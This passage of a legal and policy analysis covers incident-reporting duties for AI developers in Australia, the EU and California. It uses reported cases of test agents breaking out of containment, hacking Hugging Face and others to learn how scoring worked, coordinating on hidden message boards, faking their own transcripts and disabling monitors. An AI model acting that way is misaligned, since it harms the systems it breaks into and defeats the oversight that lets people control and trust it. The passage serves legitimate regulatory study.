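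OpenAI's wish to send a complete account is a problem only if the law allows only one report. Cyprus requires an early warning of a cyber incident within 6 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). If Australia had applied such a rule to OpenAI, counting from discovery, a brief warning would have been due on August 12 and the fuller notification by August 15. Some early warnings will be false alarms, but a company can withdraw them with a second email.

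### Google's delay in telling the public

In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) compare OpenAI's conduct with Google's. Google's model Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In the Medicare case, Albanese publicly announced the breach about six weeks after OpenAI recorded it internally.

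By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, OpenAI should get more credit for its disclosure than Google, because OpenAI wrote to the agency before anybody had asked. Google spoke publicly only after a newspaper had the story.

But not telling the public is easier to defend than not telling the owner of a hacked system. Announcing a weakness before the owner has repaired it helps other attackers, and the tabled messages show that Australian officials worried OpenAI would publish before they were ready. The owner and the regulator, however, can start limiting the damage as soon as they are told. A law could therefore set a deadline of hours or days for telling them and a longer one for telling the public, perhaps starting when the weakness is repaired.

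The Gemini case adds another difficulty because the test was not Google's own. An outside lab may see the signs of an intrusion before the developer does. If only the developer has a duty to report, the time limit for reporting may not start until the lab chooses to tell the developer. The simplest answer is to put the duty on both and accept some duplicate reports.

### What existing law could punish

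Albanese set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken the law. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Reuters that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But hacking laws are written for humans. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. When an agent acts by itself, it is hard to say who did so, and OpenAI has said the intrusion was unintentional.

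Australia's government evidently sees a similar gap in its own law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". By then it was clear that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Reporters asked Albanese whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, but he did not answer directly.

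Existing reporting rules did not help either. The experts Reuters consulted thought Australia might now amend its privacy laws to make AI companies report breaches they cause as well as those they suffer. A privacy rule would still not have covered the Medicare case if it applied only to personal information, since the agent took none.

### What Australia announced on November 10

In September the government had ordered a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) asked for advice on reporting thresholds, on AI firms' duties to notify and cooperate during incidents, and on whether existing offenses and penalties were adequate. On November 10 Albanese published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. He did not release the report, apparently for national security reasons, so outsiders cannot check its evidence.

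He also announced a new regulator for the companies that build the most advanced models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government rapidly of cybersecurity incidents. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The penalties for refusing checks and failing to notify the government rapidly are process penalties.

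None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations are for officials to "consider" time-bound reporting, and that they set no rule or start date. In late November, Mills's *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (2026) reported that the government expected to legislate in early 2027 and had not specified the penalties. By early December, the government had apparently not published a draft bill.

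The third recommendation calls for reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This wording covers events whether or not they cause harm, so it would have included the Medicare intrusion, which a duty to report only serious harm would have missed. But "misaligned behaviour" could mean almost anything a developer did not want. If one run in a million qualified, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports. Parliament could limit reporting to cases where an agent enters, or tries to enter, someone else's system without permission. That would include the failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare shortly before the successful intrusion.

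The eighth recommendation asks officials to explore two kinds of criminal penalty. One would punish egregious breaches of the regulatory duties. The other is a "failure to prevent" offense for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Under this offense, prosecutors might no longer have to prove that anybody intended the hacking, but they would still have to prove harm and a lack of reasonable care. It would therefore have most of the usual problems of penalizing harm. Albanese again gave no direct answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

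The offense could also discourage the reports the government wants. The evidence that an OpenAI agent entered the portal came from OpenAI. If the offense had existed in August, the company's email would have been close to a confession, and its lawyers might well have advised against sending it. The fourth recommendation would partly address this by protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, along the lines of Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information companies share about cyber incidents. Parliament could protect only notices that arrive by the deadline, as the FAA does with pilots' reports. Prosecutors could still use evidence from other sources.

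It is also unclear how large the fine for late notice should be. For the 26 days in the table, NHTSA's maximum daily fine for a single violation would come to about $725,000. At the rate the FSA applied to Prudential, the fine would be £26 million. Walsh thinks AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Walsh may be right about failures so serious that admitting them would force a company to withdraw its main model. But in the Medicare case the weakness was in the government's server, and reporting it promptly would have caused OpenAI little more than embarrassment, so a much smaller fine might have been enough.

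## The Hugging Face intrusion and the EU AI Office's requests for information

No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, but the European Union already had a reporting law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and to answer questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The dispute is about the Act's harm-based definition of a serious incident and its exemption for research on unreleased models.

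### How the intrusion came to light

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in a shared software store, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 10 and July 13. There they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

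Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. When it announced the attack on July 16, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI received a security alert on July 19, made the connection on July 20, and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own network and came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

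Some OpenAI employees had already seen warning signs in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after heavy agent traffic knocked out the software store, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They closed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. As at GM, some employees had important information that never reached the people who could have acted on it. A duty to report serious harm would not have helped, because no harm was apparent in May.

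On July 30, Anthropic reported a similar problem in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its review of past test records showed that its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Those two could hardly have sued or complained to a regulator, so without Anthropic's review the chance of discovery would have been close to zero.

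### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to study what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

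METR also corrected part of OpenAI's first account, which said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer.

| METR could examine | METR could not examine |
|---|---|
| The agents' behavior from June 26 to July 13 | Earlier incidents during training, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network after July 13 |
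| About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | The main model itself, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted |
| The messages on the main message board | OpenAI's other data, except what it supplied on request |
| The recollections of nine OpenAI researchers | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs were good enough |

OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. After METR pointed out that its initial set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited METR's investigators back and gave them a much larger set. But METR had no right to any of this access. It stood by its conclusions, but admitted that some of its judgment calls were affected by worry that the report would discourage other developers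 from inviting outsiders. An investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about that.

The investigation also exposed a weakness in record-keeping duties, because a developer can keep every log and still have false records that no employee has touched. The agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found faked entries, all small and easy to spot, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it checked. METR could not rule out better forgeries, partly because it had too much material to read and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. A law on AI logs would need to require developers to store them where the agents cannot change them.

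### Reports, requests, model access and fines

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. Four of the Act's articles are most relevant here.

| Article | What it provides | How a company can breach it |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Developers must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures | Reporting late or not at all |
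| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | Refusing, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to it, including its source code | Refusing access |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any of the breaches above, if intentional or negligent |

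Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for refusing information as for failing to assess and reduce a model's risks. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Under the Act, most other AI companies face a lower maximum for giving a national regulator misleading information, at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts their maximum for failing to report an incident with a high-risk system higher, at 3 percent or €15 million. Withholding evidence can also count against a company in a damages suit under the EU's new product liability rules.

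The Commission has to show at least negligence to impose these penalties. That should be fairly easy if a company's answer contradicts its own files, but it is harder if the company failed to report an incident that its engineers had noticed but its managers had not.

Articles 91 and 92 would give the AI Office much of what METR lacked. It could choose its own questions and dates, and it could ask to run the model that OpenAI shut down. But it can use Article 92 to check whether a developer complied with the law only after it has formally requested information under Article 91 and found what it obtained insufficient.

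The timing of the intrusion also favors a case about the information OpenAI gives the Commission. The duty to report incidents has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for its conduct in July, but that argument would not cover a misleading answer given in October.

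"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the first three, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the last.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
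| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer can file its first report before finishing its investigation, as long as it says what is missing. In the Medicare case, OpenAI tried to finish investigating first. If the five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack ran from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, its first report was due on July 25.

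### A duty to report that depends on harm

The Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague.

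The Commission would therefore have to prove harm and causation before it could fine a company for not reporting. The wording does make causation easier to prove than in a damages suit. In the pharmacy case, the agent would have at least "indirectly" led to the overdose, even if the pharmacist's approval broke the causal chain.

The Commission's draft guidance also lowers the standard of proof. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission published the draft in September 2025 for makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. These companies report under a different article, but the same definition applies. A company's deadline starts when it knows of a possible serious incident and sees at least a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused it (Taylor Wessing, 2025). This is much better than waiting for proof, but a company that does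 not investigate may never see that likelihood.

The definition works worst for hacking by AI agents, because the hacking may do no measurable damage, as in the Medicare case. Another example is a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as an improvised message board. Nothing was stolen, and The Next Web noted that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that has no concrete consequences. OpenAI eventually filed a report on the wiki, but The Next Web could not establish which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

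In September 2026, independent security researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

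Euractiv's headline implies that OpenAI broke the rules, but Euractiv acknowledges in the article that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be. Euractiv reported on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, so OpenAI may have done so later. Euractiv also suggested that OpenAI was reading "serious incident" narrowly, which the definition allows. To fine OpenAI over RubyGems, the Commission would have to prove what the agents did in May, that they did serious harm, and that OpenAI was at least negligent in not reporting it. Under the narrower trigger suggested above for Australia, which covers attempted intrusions, the Commission would have to prove the attempt but not the harm.

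Data protection law covers some of the gap. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, points out that a breach of personal data must be reported even if no human carried out the attack. But the duty to notify the authorities, normally within 72 hours, falls on the organization that controls the data, which in this case was the victim, Hugging Face. The two organizations that had not noticed Claude's intrusion could not have reported it until Anthropic told them.

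### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

OpenAI has another possible defense. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in the attack as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be, so the Act is a reporting law only "if we're lucky". In this case, METR attributed about 5 percent of the agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, so the attack involved at least one model that was clearly on the market. Hugging Face, a well-known company, also noticed the attack and announced it. If only the prototype had taken part, or if it had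 merely looked around, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting the incident.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by contrast, Küsters thinks the July attack probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. In the United States, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also used the attack to argue for better rules on sharing information.

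The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental break-in, even though Hugging Face's servers were real. The Commission could better argue that the exemption protects research and that attacking another company was not part of OpenAI's research. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. This helps the Commission less with the prototype, because the duties in Article 55 begin only when a model goes on the market.

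If Küsters is right, the exemption would also prevent the AI Office from demanding access to the prototype under Article 92 or fining OpenAI for refusing. A developer could also avoid most of the rules by keeping its most dangerous models for internal use. Lawmakers and legal experts have therefore asked whether the Act should cover models still in testing. A narrow amendment could leave ordinary research exempt but apply the reporting duty once a model under test reaches a system outside the developer's control. Even then, a developer could run risky experiments without telling anyone, as long as it contained them.

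### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models before this dispute ended. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests went out on August 24, three weeks after the office gained its enforcement powers, and included extra questions about Article 55 for developers whose models pose systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time but did not name the companies, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. By October 9 the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

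Reports of an investigation are less certain. On October 14, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) said Euronews had learned that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient before sending its formal requests. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. A spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

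| Claim | Has the Commission publicly confirmed it? |
|---|---|
| It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information | Yes |
| Both companies replied | Yes |
| It found their voluntary documents insufficient | No, Euronews reported it |
| It is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January | No, Bloomberg reported it from unnamed sources |
| Either company broke the law | No |

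If Euronews is right about the voluntary documents, the formal requests changed the companies' position considerably. A company that leaves something out of a voluntary submission may annoy the regulator, but an incomplete answer to a request under Article 91 can lead to a fine of 3 percent of turnover. The Commission also chooses the questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission's spokesperson, they cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. A complete answer to the first question would have to include incidents like RubyGems, whether or not OpenAI thought them serious enough to report. A request for information can therefore fill some of the gaps in the definition, if the regulator knows enough to ask about them.

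The Commission still has to check the answers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. California has sued OpenAI over the same intrusion, and evidence from that case might help the Commission spot an incomplete answer.

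### What the EU has fined companies for misleading it

The AI Office has never fined anybody, but the Commission has long punished companies for obstructing its competition cases. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about the purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told the Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. It said this in its application for approval and again in answer to a request for information. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that this had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it.

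The Commission did not have to show that the false answers had harmed consumers or changed its decision. It had considered what would happen if Facebook matched the accounts, and its approval of the purchase stood. But it discovered that the answers were false only because WhatsApp announced the change. An AI developer that misdescribes an internal test may never have to announce anything that reveals the error.

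In 2024, the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. He deleted them during a surprise inspection in 2023, after learning that the inspectors were there. The Commission reduced the fine because the company had cooperated. It could punish the deletion quickly, while still investigating whether there had been a cartel, which can take years to prove.

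Competition law differs from the AI Act in one important respect. A company can pay up to 10 percent of its turnover for taking part in a cartel but only 1 percent for misleading the investigators. Suppose an honest answer would certainly lead to a fine of S for the underlying violation. With C and p as in the reporting model above, a misleading answer is cheaper when

p(S + C) < S, or p < S/(S + C).

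With the maximum fines in a cartel case, S is 10 percent and C is 1 percent, so lying is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is at least 91 percent. Under the AI Act both are 3 percent, so the threshold falls to 50 percent. This assumes the Commission can impose the maximum for each breach separately, as the merger rules allowed it to do for Facebook's two false answers. Article 101 does not state this explicitly. If a single limit of 3 percent covers all breaches, a company that already expects the maximum fine does not risk a larger one by lying.

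EU courts have also held since 1989 that the Commission can demand facts and documents in competition cases but cannot force a company to admit a violation. If the same limit applies under the AI Act, the AI Office could ask OpenAI what its agents did at RubyGems, but not whether OpenAI should have reported it.

Past fines were also well below the maximum. Facebook paid about 0.4 percent of its annual revenue, and International Flavors & Fragrances about 0.15 percent. At those rates, an AI developer with a turnover of €10 billion would pay between €15 million and €40 million for misleading the AI Office. In the earlier example of a company with a dangerous fault, the process penalty had to exceed $300 million before reporting the fault became cheaper than hiding it. Even the maximum fine for a developer with a €10 billion turnover would be only about that amount.

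## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the state reporting laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cannot fine an AI company just for refusing to answer his questions, as the European Commission can. When he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, he alleged that the company had obstructed his investigation, but he used the allegation to support claims about other conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, alleging that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

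### What the state says OpenAI withheld

California Attorney General Bonta began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in September. His *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena, which OpenAI received on September 30. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena.

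According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Investigators can't tell from that count how many of the incidents reached anyone else's systems, and the state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had found. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri called OpenAI's response to the intrusion extensive and transparent, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

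This defense is partly persuasive. METR's report on the attack is unusually detailed, and a company can properly answer a subpoena with a published document if it contains what the investigators asked for. But METR studied one attack over less than three weeks, so its report isn't enough to answer a question about more than 80 incidents.

The two sides seem to disagree about who discovered the intrusion. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own security team discovered the intrusion. The company's alerts and emails from July would probably settle the matter, so the state has good reason to want internal records as well as blog posts.

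### What refusing a subpoena costs

The head of a California department can issue a subpoena during an investigation without first asking a judge. If a company refuses to comply, the California Legislature's *Government Code section 11187* lets the department head ask a superior court to enforce the subpoena. The court hears the company's reasons and, if the subpoena was valid, orders the company to hand over the papers. Under *Government Code section 11188*, a company that disobeys that order is in contempt of court.

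The first refusal therefore carries no fine. Even for contempt, California's general statute allows at most a $1,000 fine and five days in jail. A judge can also jail a person who is able to obey the order until they do so. That might frighten an executive, but a judge cannot jail a company. Refusing gives OpenAI more time, and the main drawbacks are legal fees and bad publicity.

The state usually wins disputes over its subpoenas if it has drafted them carefully. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Brovelli v. Superior Court*, 56 Cal.2d 524 (1961). The court held that the attorney general could demand a company's records before bringing formal proceedings, as long as the investigation was within his authority and the demand was reasonably relevant and not too indefinite.

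Enforcing the subpoena would have given Bonta documents, but it would not have penalized OpenAI or changed how it tests its models. The lawsuit seeks both a penalty and changes to testing, and the alleged refusal helps his case. Bonta argues that nobody knows the extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been open about them, which is a reason for a judge to order changes now. The alleged refusal is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public assurances that it tests models under strict control. At trial, California's evidence code allows a judge or jury to consider a party's willful suppression of evidence when deciding what to infer from the other evidence. However, withholding documents from an investigator is not always suppression, and the code forbids any inference from a valid claim of privilege.

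Suing also gives the state a stronger way to get the documents. Both sides in a lawsuit must answer each other's requests for evidence. If a party keeps defying orders to do so, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs, treat disputed facts as proved against it or, in extreme cases, enter judgment against it. A company with billions of dollars at stake has more to fear from these sanctions than from a $1,000 fine.

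The complaint may make other companies less candid, though. OpenAI's most useful answer was its admission of more than 80 incidents, and within weeks California used it in the lawsuit as evidence of how dangerous the company is. A lawyer at another AI developer might conclude that giving no number is safer. Prosecutors can reduce this effect by seeking smaller penalties for incidents that companies disclose, although Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning supports only a small discount once a subpoena has arrived.

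### What the state has to prove about harm

| Claim or procedure | What the state must prove | Must it prove harm? | What it can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition: misleading statements | OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive the public | No | Up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, profits and a court order |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI was a substantial cause of an unreasonable interference with the rights of many people | Yes, though a serious threat may be enough | An order to end the nuisance |
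| Enforcement of the subpoena | The subpoena was valid and OpenAI did not comply | No | An order, then contempt |
| SB 53: failure to report | OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident and did not report it in time | For most kinds of incident | Up to $1 million per violation |

The deception claim is the easiest for the state to prove. A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but the attorney general does not have to show that anybody believed the misleading statement or lost anything because of it. He has to compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring that its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

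The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Each violation could cost the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, a combined $5,000. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, $88 million if it counted the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the agents allegedly took against Hugging Face, and $5 billion if it counted a million Californians who had read a misleading promise. OpenAI's publicity about its safeguards could therefore cost it far more than the hacking. In a 2022 case about pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court let California collect about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

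A penalty for deception lets the state enforce promises that no statute required, but a company can avoid the penalty by promising less. If OpenAI had never described its monitoring, the state would have had a weaker case against it for the same carelessness.

The nuisance claim is closer to a penalty for harm. In 2021 an Orange County judge rejected several local governments' nuisance claims against opioid makers because the governments had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. Causation is easier to prove here, since OpenAI accepts that its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the attack affected one company, and a public nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people. The state argues that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that uses a computer or the internet. To win on that argument, the state needs a judge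 to accept a forecast about models that OpenAI has not finished building.

Working out what profits OpenAI should surrender might be even harder. OpenAI presumably sold nothing that used the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack, so the state would have to show what OpenAI saved or earned by testing carelessly.

### Who has to report under SB 53

The complaint's caption lists the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models. The attorney general also enforces SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. He could also pursue a breach of SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law, because that law covers unlawful business practices.

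The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* explains that a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as a large frontier developer and has extra duties. The law firm ZwillGen notes that all frontier developers must report incidents. The fines apply only to large ones, so a small developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not owe the civil penalty. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

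A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed 72 hours for every report.

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

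| Event | Does somebody have to be hurt? | Does it fit the known incidents of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gets into, changes or steals a model's weights | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | The harm must come from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | The loss of control fits, but nobody is known to have been injured |
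| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk | Possibly |

Under SB 53's third definition, OpenAI could lose control of agents 80 times without having to report any of the incidents to the state. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader on this point because it also includes serious harm to property.

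SB 53's fourth definition might have covered some of OpenAI's incidents, such as the falsified transcripts that METR found. According to Boone's description of the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but the July test measured hacking. OpenAI could still argue that small forgeries did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. An expert would have to assess that risk, so the parties could still dispute how dangerous the model was, even though this definition avoids the dispute about injury.

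Another weakness is that the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions telling the models how to behave. An agent that disables its monitor may therefore also keep the deadline from starting. Requiring developers to test their monitors regularly would help, as a similar requirement would with Tesla's crash data.

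SB 53 handles unreleased models better than the EU AI Act does. It has no general exemption for testing before release, and a developer's incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* also describes reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, which large developers must normally send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months. Both kinds of report could cover a prototype that never reaches a customer.

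But SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim. If the Medicare intrusion had counted as a critical safety incident, the law would have required OpenAI to notify an office in California by August 27, but not to tell Services Australia. OpenAI later adopted a more useful rule voluntarily. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI's September 30 update announced it had notified 100 outside organizations. It sent notices where its models had bypassed somebody's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed outside websites or services. A legislature could copy the first of these tests, which requires no proof of harm, and add a deadline.

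### False statements and employees who talk

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it or for lying about whether they follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is too low to make a company admit a fault that would cost it $100 million.

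The first public dispute over the law was about OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. A company benefits from ambiguous wording when it writes the rule that the state later enforces against it. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the company to settle ambiguities in writing before each release.

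OpenAI has since asked for a stronger version of SB 53. Such a law might well have required the company to report some of the 80 incidents it allegedly would not describe.

Employees may be the state's best source when a company says little. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. It does not clearly protect someone who talks to a private evaluator. Duball recounts that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, and that one had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak to outsiders, which makes problems less likely to be discovered.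 The state could offset this by telling employees plainly that they can safely report to the state instead.

### New York and Illinois

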